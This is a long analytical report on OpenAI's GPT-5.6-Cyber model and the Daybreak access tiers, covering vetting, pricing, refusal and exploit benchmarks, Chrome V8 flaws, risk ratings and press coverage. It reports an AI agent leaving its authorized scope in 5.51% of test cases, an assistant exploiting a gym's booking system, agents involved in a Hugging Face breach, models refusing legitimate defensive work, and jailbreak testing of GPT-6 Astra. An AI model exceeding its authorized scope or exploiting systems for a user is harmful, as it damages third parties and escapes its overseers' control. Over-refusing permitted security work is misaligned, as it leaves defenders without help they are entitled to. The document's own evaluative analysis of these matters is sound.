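
Much therefore depends on the partner. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) recommended that providers write into their contracts which systems they may test and who can approve advanced actions, and keep enough records to reconstruct what the model did. It also warned firms without offensive-security specialists not to treat Red as a shortcut into penetration testing. That warning is sound, because a model that can build an exploit doesn't give its user the experience to know when running it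 would crash a client's payment system.

Some partners were still at an early stage. Cisco said it was "exploring" how to integrate the models with its platforms. In its statement on OpenAI's August *Daybreak Cyber partner program* page, Akamai still referred to GPT-5.5 with TAC and said it looked forward to evaluating how to use it. The list of partners shows wide interest, but not how many customers were already getting help. A later version of the page gives more specific uses. Sophos uses the models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the results. OpenAI says Cisco is "validating" both tiers in tools that scan add-ons for AI agents.

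OpenAI continued to ban companies outside the partner programme from passing access to their customers. The ban makes sense because one approved company could otherwise give thousands of unvetted people access to a model with fewer safeguards.

The ban is less clear for small penetration-testing firms, which test their clients' systems. OpenAI's November overview allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but its onboarding guide restricts access to a team's internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A firm with a signed client contract seems to meet the permission rule but break the internal-use rule. It could apply to become a partner, but OpenAI selects partners and doesn't promise them access. Until OpenAI resolves this, such a firm would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing.

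### What GPT-5.6-Cyber costs

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The input price is two and a half times the $5 listed for GPT-5.5.

For example, an agent's run would cost $65 if it read 4 million tokens of code and notes ($50) and wrote 200,000 tokens ($15). Agents often resend the same material, and OpenAI charges only a tenth of the input price when it can reuse a stored copy, so the bill could be much lower. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request.

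The model also tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its reasoning is usually longer. It accepts less text at once (400,000 tokens, compared with about 1.05 million for Daybreak Blue), which may matter to a team working on a very large codebase.

For a company that pays specialists to look for vulnerabilities, $65 is a small expense. It could matter more to a volunteer who wants to scan a project every night, which would cost nearly $2,000 a month, but that volunteer would probably be using Blue.

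## GPT-5.6-Cyber: what it was trained to do and how it tested

OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to perform better at some specialized security tasks and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. Test results can make these two effects hard to separate, because a model may fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because it refuses.

The specialized tasks include finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. Attackers often need a chain because well-protected software has several layers of defence. On a phone, for example, a flaw in one app may give an intruder control of that app, but the operating system isolates it from the rest of the phone, so the intruder needs a second flaw to get further. To judge how serious the first flaw is, a defender has to work out whether such a second flaw exists.

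The other aim was a response to complaints from security researchers who, according to OpenAI, had met "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber even after passing the stricter vetting for it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training data or method for either aim, so the test results are the main evidence of what changed.

### How often the model completes sensitive requests

OpenAI created the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to measure the drop in refusals. The test consists of requests for exploit chains, ways to bypass a login check or gain more rights on a system than its owner granted, and other advanced work. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

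| Model and access | Requests completed | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with default safeguards | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | +0.5 points |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 95.0% | +93.0 points |

On these requests, lifting the screening added half a point and changing the model added 93, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. If Blue keeps a few blocks that Red drops, some of the 93 points come from removing those blocks, but probably not many. In OpenAI's published example, about decrypting Chrome's cookies, Sol's reply in Blue began "I can't provide code", which looks like a trained refusal rather than a filter cutting the model off.

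Even effective screening could make only a half-point difference if the model refuses the same requests anyway. To measure how much the screening stops by itself, OpenAI would have to test it with a model that doesn't refuse, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it didn't report results for that combination.

The screening matters a great deal for other requests. In the ExploitGym experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 itself usually did not refuse the tasks, and OpenAI's filters were the main obstacle.

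The 2.0% figure is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence, because OpenAI built this test around the requests that Sol is most likely to refuse. A hospital's security team could benefit greatly from Blue without ever sending such a request.

The Next Web concluded from the completion rates that the headline change was compliance, "not raw intelligence." That is right about this test but doesn't fully describe the model, which also got better at some tasks and worse at others.

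### From 57% to 95%

GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialized model. The share of requests not completed fell from 42.7% to 5.0%, a reduction by a factor of more than eight.

The difference is larger in a long job, such as a penetration test with five sensitive steps that the agent must complete in order. If each model completed each step at the rate it did in the test, independently of the other steps, GPT-5.5-Cyber would get through all five about 6% of the time (0.573^5) and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 77% of the time. In practice, a model that accepts the first step is probably more likely to accept the second, so the true gap may be smaller. But the calculation helps explain why researchers still complained when their model accepted most requests.

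The 95% figure also measures the model's willingness to answer requests, not its chance of producing a working exploit. OpenAI describes the test as measuring how often models "will respond" to requests, and it doesn't explain how it decides that a response counts as complete, so a model could presumably get credit for an exploit that doesn't work.

OpenAI hasn't said what the remaining 5% consists of. It could be requests the company still wants the model to decline, or requests the model declines only out of leftover caution.

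### Tests of skill

OpenAI published four other comparisons, two of which went against the new model:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs code | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Zero-day severity: find new flaws in current software and judge how serious they are | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue |
| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing: find flaws and report them well | Better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, worse than GPT-5.6 Sol |
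| ExploitBench: develop a known V8 flaw into a full exploit | Worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in Blue at 300 turns, with a smaller gap at 600 |

**Zero-day severity.** OpenAI gives the model the current release of an open-source project and asks it to demonstrate vulnerabilities with the greatest possible impact and provide a technical write-up. It then scores how serious the findings are, how accurately the model judged their severity, and how good the write-up is. Accurate severity judgements help maintainers decide which reports to read first.

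OpenAI credits the new model's lead to its specialized training, but some of the lead could come from Sol declining or cautiously answering requests for the most damaging demonstration possible. OpenAI didn't report how often that happened.

In one test, an agent gets an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities in a codebase that contains at least one known flaw. It earns points for finding severe, actionable flaws (new or known), for a working demonstration, and for a good report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol, and OpenAI believes this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

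That explanation may be correct, but the score combines finding flaws with describing them, so the model may also have found fewer. The zero-day test also graded write-ups, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did best on it. Thin reports are a defect either way, because they leave more work for the people who confirm and repair flaws, and Trail of Bits already considered that work the labour-intensive part.

**ExploitBench** contains 41 known flaws in V8, and an agent normally gets five attempts at each. According to its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI scores each flaw by the share of the 16 capabilities that the agent showed in at least one attempt, then averages the scores over all 41 flaws. An agent that showed eight capabilities on one flaw would score 50% for it, even if it never produced a finished exploit.

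ExploitGym gives no such partial credit. It also covers a wider range of software. Of the 869 challenges in the version OpenAI used in July, 502 involved ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 involved V8 and 186 involved the Linux kernel. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder because more of V8's defences stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. So a model that leads on one test could easily trail on the other.

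The turn limit also seems to have lowered GPT-5.6-Cyber's results. A turn is one round in which the agent acts and sees the result. Sol solved the tasks with fewer tokens and did best in the standard setting of 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit, which suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber had been running out of turns on some tasks, but Sol still did better. For work like this, a team with Blue access may have no reason to apply for Red.

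The ExploitBench result also shows that Sol's refusals depend heavily on the request. In Blue, Sol completed only 2% of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's refusal test, yet it was the best of the models at exploiting V8 flaws in that benchmark. Sol evidently has much of the skill needed to exploit such flaws and uses it when the task looks like a controlled exercise.

None of these comparisons tested whether the model does only what it has permission to do. OpenAI ran them itself and designed the refusal, zero-day and report-writing tests.

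### Why the ExploitGym scores don't line up

GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it replaced, when OpenAI compared the two in August 2026, but the ExploitGym scores OpenAI published in other months make it look worse. OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November launch from 凤凰网, also includes the 32.1% score.

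The likely explanation is that the test changed. In August, OpenAI used what it called a "new internal implementation", with hardened, isolated environments and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. The Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July had given it good reason to rebuild the test.

A rebuilt test can produce lower scores from equally capable models, for example because agents without internet access can't look for answers online. The set of tasks can also differ. Wang and colleagues used 898, while OpenAI's July version had 869. Time limits matter too, and OpenAI reported its July results under both two-hour and six-hour caps. It didn't publish the settings behind the June score, so nobody outside the company can convert the old numbers into new ones.

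Scores can be compared safely only within a single announcement. In the August results, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber under that month's conditions. In the November results, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% against 32.1%, a relative gain of 51%. The nine-point difference between June's 39.5% and November's 48.5% is not a valid measure of progress. The November run may also have differed from the August one in some details.

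### The flaws in Chrome

OpenAI also used the finished model to look for flaws in real software. The best-documented result is a pair of previously unknown flaws in V8, which OpenAI's researchers validated and reported privately to Google.

In the first flaw, V8 wrongly skipped a safety check, so a malicious web page could read or change memory it should not have been able to access. Google fixed this flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-15903 in a public catalogue of known software flaws. The second flaw let an attacker escape the V8 heap sandbox, a barrier meant to contain memory errors inside the engine.

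The catalogue entry hosted by MITRE (2026) confirms much of this. Google reserved the entry's number on 15 July and published the entry on 20 July, three weeks before OpenAI announced the model. The flaw affects versions of Chrome before 150.0.7871.128, and to exploit it an attacker would need to get someone to open a specially made page. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and, in an assessment dated 23 July, listed no known exploitation.

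OpenAI says it studied V8 after GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished training, so training must have ended by about mid-July, roughly four weeks before release. OpenAI lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 16 February 2026, so the model can't have learned about the flaw from the July entry during training.

But the entry doesn't include the name of a finder. An outsider can check that the flaw existed, that it was serious and that Google fixed it, but has only OpenAI's word that an AI model found it.

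Press accounts differ on whether the identifier covers both flaws or only one. The Next Web applied it to both, while Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, wrote that Google had fixed one of the two under that number. Jungco's version fits the evidence better, because OpenAI's explanation of the identifier describes only the missing check, and the public entry describes code running "inside a sandbox" without mentioning an escape. OpenAI didn't say whether Google had fixed the second flaw or given it its own identifier.

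The two flaws got past only Chrome's inner barrier, within V8. To take over the machine, an attacker would still have needed a way through the outer sandbox, which separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that the flaws together could escape the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI did not claim that.

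### Findings that nobody outside can check

OpenAI listed three more groups of findings without naming the products:

- **A popular mobile operating system:** at least five vulnerabilities, including a chain that lets an untrusted app gain higher privileges on the phone.
- **A popular database:** three critical vulnerabilities, including a way to run code on it remotely.
- **A popular operating system's kernel (its core):** more than 400 vulnerabilities that can lead to someone gaining higher privileges.

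OpenAI said it was working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the vulnerabilities. It is normal not to name the affected software while fixes are under way, because attackers would otherwise know where to look. But this leaves readers with no identifiers, patches or statements from the software's makers to check.

The kernel figure is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI didn't say how many of the more than 400 findings it reported in August came with working demonstrations. It had given that number in June for GPT-5.5-Cyber's Linux kernel findings. If the August findings are all real, reviewing and fixing them will be a lot of work for the kernel's developers.

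Outside testing of the base model makes the claims easier to believe. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a zero-day that Sol found in a widely used open-source database, which could have let someone with only a restricted, read-only account run commands on the database server. Sol also found a flaw in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data. These flaws may or may not be on OpenAI's list, but they show that the general model could already find serious problems in the same kinds of software. It isn't surprising that a version trained for the job could find more.

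OpenAI also quoted an early customer, Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work "in under a day" that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. The benchmarks can't replace a specialist's account of using the model on real research. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and Atkinson didn't identify the task.

### Why OpenAI rated it High

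OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and rated it High in cybersecurity, the same as Sol and below Critical. OpenAI said the model had improved on some specialized tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach the Critical threshold. ExploitGym and ExploitBench don't determine the rating, because OpenAI treats both as informational and sets no threshold on either.

The detailed evidence OpenAI has published is about Sol. OpenAI checked it for Critical capability with an internal test called VulnLMP, in which a model spends days searching widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, for vulnerabilities and follows many leads in parallel. A crash alone counts only as a lead, and the model has to produce evidence that a separate system can confirm.

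Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of the program. In one case it got further than GPT-5.5, which had only managed to crash the software with the same flaw. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit chain against a real target. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgement in exploit development: choosing which leads deserved more effort, turning crashes into something controllable and discarding dead ends.

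Outside tests of Sol, which OpenAI summarized in the same system card, also found limits. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting zero-days in current products. It solved 19, but none of the nine in the hardest group. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if it already had a way in. Neither result shows that Sol can reliably defeat hardened systems by itself.

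This evidence doesn't fully apply to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical largely because it was weak at developing exploits, and then trained the new model to be better at developing them. The findings OpenAI announced also sound closer to the Critical definition than anything it had reported for Sol. They include chains in V8 and in a mobile operating system, and a remote route into a database.

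A model can produce all of this and still be rated High, however, because the Critical condition on zero-days requires them across many hardened systems, without human help. The V8 flaws didn't give access to the computer itself, and OpenAI's researchers were involved in the work. The model was much nearer the threshold if they only confirmed finished results than if they supplied the judgement that Sol lacked by choosing the targets, dropping bad leads and helping the model when it got stuck. OpenAI says in its announcement that its researchers validated the V8 findings, but it doesn't say how much they guided the search.

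OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the rating later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, calls Astra the company's first model to reach Critical, which implies that OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below that level.

### The missing system card

A system card would be the natural place to explain how much help the model had. OpenAI promised to publish one, with further evaluations of GPT-5.6-Cyber, "at a later date", but appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

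In September, OpenAI added appendices to the Astra card for two smaller GPT-6 models and a set of always-on agents, but none for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The successor came out on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* linked to that model's system card the same day.

For the 87 days between the two launches, organizations that used GPT-5.6-Cyber had a blog post about the model itself and a long system card about its base model. The missing documentation matters most for misbehaviour by the model, a risk OpenAI had acknowledged at launch. The August announcement gave no figure for how often GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its instructions. OpenAI published one in November to compare it with the new model. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6-Cyber left its authorized scope in 5.51% of cases when it had no special safety instructions.

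## How the security press and outside observers received the expansion

Most early reports on the August launch summarized OpenAI's announcement. SiliconANGLE, Help Net Security and The Stack added little to it, though The Stack called the people who would get GPT-5.6-Cyber an "inner circle". Among the outlets that added more, Axios connected the release to defenders' complaints about refusals. The Next Web examined how it fitted OpenAI's own rules, and Jungco, writing in eSecurity Planet, looked at what it required of customers. The Hacker News (2026) cited outside research on how well AI models repair software flaws.

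Outside testers had examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but nobody without a commercial tie to OpenAI seems to have published a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. Only approved users could get the model, and OpenAI had delayed its system card. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* said the outlet had been unable to verify OpenAI's figures. The other outlets that printed the figures could not verify them either.

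There was also little expert comment on the launch itself. McCann (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, quoted Fulgence Amegble, a network specialist at BestSelf Behavioral, who said OpenAI was trying to help defenders without creating "a new distribution path for offensive misuse". His comment describes OpenAI's aim but doesn't assess whether the tiers achieve it. The OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classed the launch as an "AI Hazard", meaning a credible risk of harm that hasn't happened yet. But an AI system generated that label, and the OECD tells readers not to report it as an official view.

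Most of the informed opinion comes from the weeks and months around the launch, and some of it is more about Anthropic's restrictions than OpenAI's.

### One model delayed, another released

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. On Monday it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. The Next Web put this contrast in its headline but argued that OpenAI had not reversed itself. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and it released GPT-5.6-Cyber because it had rated that model High. The Next Web interpreted the framework as dealing with how capable a model is, and saw the choice of who may use it as a separate decision.

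This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Fewer refusals alone don't raise a model's rating, because OpenAI already tests versions that hardly ever refuse. But GPT-5.6-Cyber also had some new skill, and readers had only OpenAI's word that it wasn't enough to raise the rating.

The Next Web treated capability and access as slightly more separate than they were. OpenAI had trained away most of GPT-5.6-Cyber's refusals, so it depended on careful selection of users to meet the framework's standard for safeguards. If the vetting were weak, the release could violate the framework even though the High rating was correct.

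The Next Web also complained that OpenAI still couldn't say how its agents had got into Hugging Face. The complaint was slightly overstated after the Black Hat talk, but OpenAI's full report was more than two weeks away. OpenAI had said in its announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved in the breach, though Sol, the model it is based on, had played a small part.

A more cautious company might have published its investigation first, but the delay would have hurt approved researchers, who were still getting refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber.

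### The complaints about refusals

Axios presented the launch in the context of AI models repeatedly refusing to help defenders, a problem security researchers had described in some detail two weeks earlier. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said in *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that researchers can hardly confirm a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, because it may be almost impossible to reach or exist only in a rare configuration.

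The article also reported that even after a user had passed verification, the same request could get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. For a consultant with a client deadline, unpredictable responses may be worse than a consistent refusal, because the consultant can't plan around them.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose to guardrails built for the general public. When a model refuses to explain an exploit or unscramble malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, whose usual cloud model refused to do forensic work on the July breach. Switching to GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, delayed the response. Hugging Face was able to switch because hosting such models is its business, but Bianco points out that most organizations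 lack the expertise to do the same in a crisis.

The most direct endorsement of the new model came from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who said that "reducing unnecessary refusals helps authorized researchers preserve momentum". SpecterOps had early access as a customer, and OpenAI printed the comment in its own announcement, so it is hardly independent. In May, however, Atkinson had questioned whether better flaw-finding would do much to limit the damage from break-ins. The two views are compatible, since a tool can speed up specialists' research without solving their clients' biggest problem.

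Applying for access can be a burden. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how the blogger, a senior engineer, used Anthropic's Claude Code on a product they were responsible for. The tool found a security flaw with a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from Anthropic, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, with no promise of approval. OpenAI also requires individuals who want Daybreak to prove their identity, and it can turn them down.

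Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a strong reason to keep refusals for the general public. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but few doctors commit murder, because the long training that gives them the skill also teaches a code of ethics. A person who gets the same ability from an AI model skips that training and often belongs to no professional community. The argument doesn't count against tiers like OpenAI's, since vetting is largely meant to find people who do belong to one.

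Bianco and techtipsy reply that criminals don't have to ask for access, because they can download models that rarely refuse or remove the safety training from other models. This argument applies less to the unskilled people Schneier worries about.

For specialists, the August change looks overdue. Daybreak Red addressed their complaint much more fully than GPT-5.5-Cyber had. It did less for people like techtipsy, who mostly want to repair their own products. They would more likely get Daybreak Blue, which keeps the model's trained refusals.

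### Vetting, monitoring and the customer's own controls

With most refusals gone, teams have to rely more on other protections. Jungco argued that the more freedom a team gives the model, the more carefully the team has to control where the model can work, what it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. On this view, GPT-5.6-Cyber would be most useful to teams that already run tightly limited and supervised tests.

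In June, before the tiers existed, Kale (2026) had made a related argument in *The waitlist is not the control*: admission to a vendor's programme doesn't mean a company is ready to use cyber AI. A bank could pass all of OpenAI's checks and still give an agent a password that opens far more systems than the job requires.

McCann gives a small example of how this can go wrong even when the user is honest. Someone in Australia asked an AI assistant to get them into a fully booked gym class, and it did so by exploiting a weakness in the gym's booking system. A penetration tester's agent refuses fewer requests and works on more important systems.

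In OpenAI's defence, customers have to do some of this work themselves. Only the bank knows which of its servers handle payments, and an experienced testing firm already agrees written limits with each client. But OpenAI left most of the controls on agents optional, so their strength will vary widely between customers.

The vetting is harder still for outsiders to judge. OpenAI says it wants "qualified enterprise customers and cybersecurity practitioners", and its help pages list some of the factors it considers. In the August announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many applicants it had rejected, how many approved users it had later removed or how often it had caught one misusing a model. Without these figures, readers can't tell how strict the process is.

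OpenAI has a fair reason to keep some details private, because an attacker could use a full list of checks to prepare a convincing application. It could still publish totals or let an independent auditor examine a sample of decisions.

### Unnamed findings and a closing window

The Next Web praised the Chrome fix as a public good "with a paper trail", which it considered rare in this field. It was less impressed by the hundreds of kernel findings waiting in a disclosure process that outsiders can't see. Help Net Security also noted that OpenAI hadn't identified the affected projects.

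OpenAI has less reason to withhold the names as fixes appear, because it can then link each claim to a product and a public identifier, as it did for Chrome.

Even a real finding protects nobody until someone repairs it. The Hacker News cited research by 1Password, which makes a password manager, on patches written by AI models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Result of the AI-written patch | Average share |
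|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These results look far worse than the patching success that Shi and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. The two studies used different tasks and standards, so they don't directly contradict each other, and neither tested GPT-5.6-Cyber. But 1Password's figures are a good reason not to count 400 kernel findings as 400 repairs.

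The Next Web also criticised the title of OpenAI's announcement, which refers to a narrowing window for defence. The outlet called OpenAI's argument "a reasonable bet and an unfalsifiable one", and added that if OpenAI is wrong, the harm falls on everyone who runs the software its models examine.

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies repeated the warning in an open letter. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), which reproduces part of Axios' report, says the signatories warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. The letter shows that this view is common in the industry, but it is weaker evidence that the view is correct, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the tools that worried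 organizations would buy.

"Months" is more precise than "narrowing", but the warning is still hard to test. If the attacks don't come, the warning may have been wrong, or organizations may have heeded it and fixed their systems in time.

Parts of the argument are easier to check. Enterprise DNA, a company that offers data and AI training, described the window as the time until similar models become available without vetting. Researchers could measure that by running each new downloadable model on ExploitGym to see when one matches GPT-5.6-Cyber under the same conditions. They could also track how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure. The Hacker News reported that AI had already shortened that time, but that attackers' use of AI hadn't led to new or sophisticated techniques. The word "unfalsifiable" therefore fits the claim that OpenAI chose the best moment to act, but is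 too strong for the claim that attackers are catching up.

Some security professionals accept that there is a window but doubt that access to models is what defenders need most. In CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside researchers to find flaws, wrote that "the bottleneck was never the AI model". Lohrmann, another expert in the article, urged organizations to act immediately. In CRN's analysis, organizations would need as much time as possible because they would have to change their patching schedules drastically. Daybreak can help them find and write fixes, but they must still approve any downtime, such as an afternoon offline for a hospital's servers.

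### Who chooses the defenders

In June, two months before the new tiers, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies had gained a new kind of power over the security industry. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also competed on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access benefits the AI companies commercially, because they can keep dangerous abilities away from most people and still charge for them.

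Suppose two firms bid to test an airline's systems, and only one has access to Daybreak Red. If GPT-5.6-Cyber does in a day what used to take weeks, that firm can offer a lower price or a more thorough test. The other may have equally good staff and no way to appeal its lack of access. The August expansion made access more valuable, because OpenAI's partners could now apply to use the specialized models in products and services they sell.

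Letting the government decide who may use these models would not obviously be better. After the June order against Anthropic, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that this question was quietly moving out of "open politics". Security experts also had practical objections. Alex Stamos, who led the open letter against the order, told Axios that officials had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

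OpenAI responds that it wants to set objective criteria for access and include as many legitimate defenders as possible. Its long list of partners partly supports this, though most of the companies on it are large.

Experts told Axios in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that organizations can defend themselves against AI-driven attacks without the most advanced models. This matters because cost and changing access rules put those models out of reach for most small and medium-sized companies. The experts' view should reassure a dentist's office that mainly needs to install its updates, but it doesn't help a small security firm whose competitor has better tools.

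Some researchers bypass the AI companies by running open models on their own machines. Paolo Stagno, the technology chief of Crowdfense, which buys zero-day exploits, told InternetUA that colleagues use the leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering, but look for flaws and develop exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak would put users at risk before a fix exists. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as the GLM family.

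Bianco recommends something similar as a general policy. Security teams should record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback for when one does, so that they have what Bianco calls "operational sovereignty", the final say over what their AI may do. Bianco works for Cisco, which is itself one of OpenAI's Daybreak partners. A team in Daybreak Red would meet fewer refusals, but OpenAI could still change the rules or withdraw the team's access.

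The two companies' power depends on how good the alternatives are. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Enterprise DNA called the gap between general AI and Daybreak Red "significant". OpenAI's August results can't settle the disagreement because OpenAI compared its models only with one another.

### Errors in the coverage

Several mistaken claims appeared in reports and commentary on the launch:

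| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. |
| Daybreak began in June. | OpenAI launched it on 11 May and expanded it on 22 June. |
| Astra had reached the Critical level by 10 August. | OpenAI could not yet rule that out. It rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. |
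| OpenAI planned no further releases. | OpenAI had said that no upcoming model took part in the Hugging Face breach. |
| Only partner companies could get GPT-5.6-Cyber. | Approved individuals and other organizations could also apply in August. |
| GPT-5.6 Sol completes 1.5% of defenders' usual requests. | The figure comes from a test made up of advanced, high-risk requests. |

The first error makes the launch appear to introduce a level of danger that was six months old. The public could already use models that OpenAI rated High, and Fortune (2026) had correctly reported the February rating in April.

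TechRadar dated Daybreak's launch to June, while SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News dated it to May. TechRadar probably took its date from OpenAI's announcement of 22 June, because it lists the parts of the programme that OpenAI presented that day, including Patch the Planet and the partner programme. But OpenAI wrote that day that it was already "expanding" Daybreak.

The Astra error started with Axios, and Jungco repeated it two days later, crediting Axios. Help Net Security reported more carefully that preliminary tests had raised the chance that Astra could reach the top level. The error affects the argument about timing because it presents a precaution as a confirmed finding.

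The Next Web misread an awkward sentence in OpenAI's announcement. After denying that GPT-5.6-Cyber was involved in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI added, "nor are any other models planned for an upcoming release." OpenAI meant that the models it planned to release hadn't been involved either, but The Next Web took the sentence to mean that OpenAI planned no more releases. The announcement also promised more alignment work on "upcoming Daybreak releases", and The Next Web reported that promise a few paragraphs later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

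SiliconANGLE made a smaller slip when it called one of the benchmarks "ExploitGym2". The 2 was the number of a footnote.

TechRadar's reading of the 1.5% figure could mislead customers more seriously. It said the test covered the requests defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities. A security manager who believed that might conclude that Sol was useless for checking the company's own code. In the practitioner's guide *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras remarks that OpenAI's cyber announcements are "easy to mix together" and gives readers better advice, which is to start with an ordinary defensive scan of code they own and apply for trusted access if the safeguards get in the way.

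## September to December 2026: how the tiers changed after August

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it to the public on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

The August arrangement became harder to maintain because Astra, a general model available outside Daybreak, had a higher danger rating than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to Daybreak Red. OpenAI kept the standard safeguards on Astra for people outside Daybreak and reduced the model's refusals only for customers in Red.

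### A Critical model for general use

OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's controls since early August. Without that earlier work, two days would have been very little time to prepare the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires for a Critical model. According to its system card, OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely for coding.

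Those measures mainly deal with theft of the model and misbehaviour inside OpenAI. To protect the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It tested this resistance in two ways, both without the classifiers that add protection in public use.

In one test, attacker models wrote the prompts, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. In the other test, an attacker could read each answer and change its approach, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, and the result is stronger evidence because OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and they differed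 a lot from the ones it had used.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found ways past the safeguards on both GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol, so someone would probably find a way past Astra's eventually. A jailbreak would also be more useful to an attacker than before, since it could give access to a Critical model.

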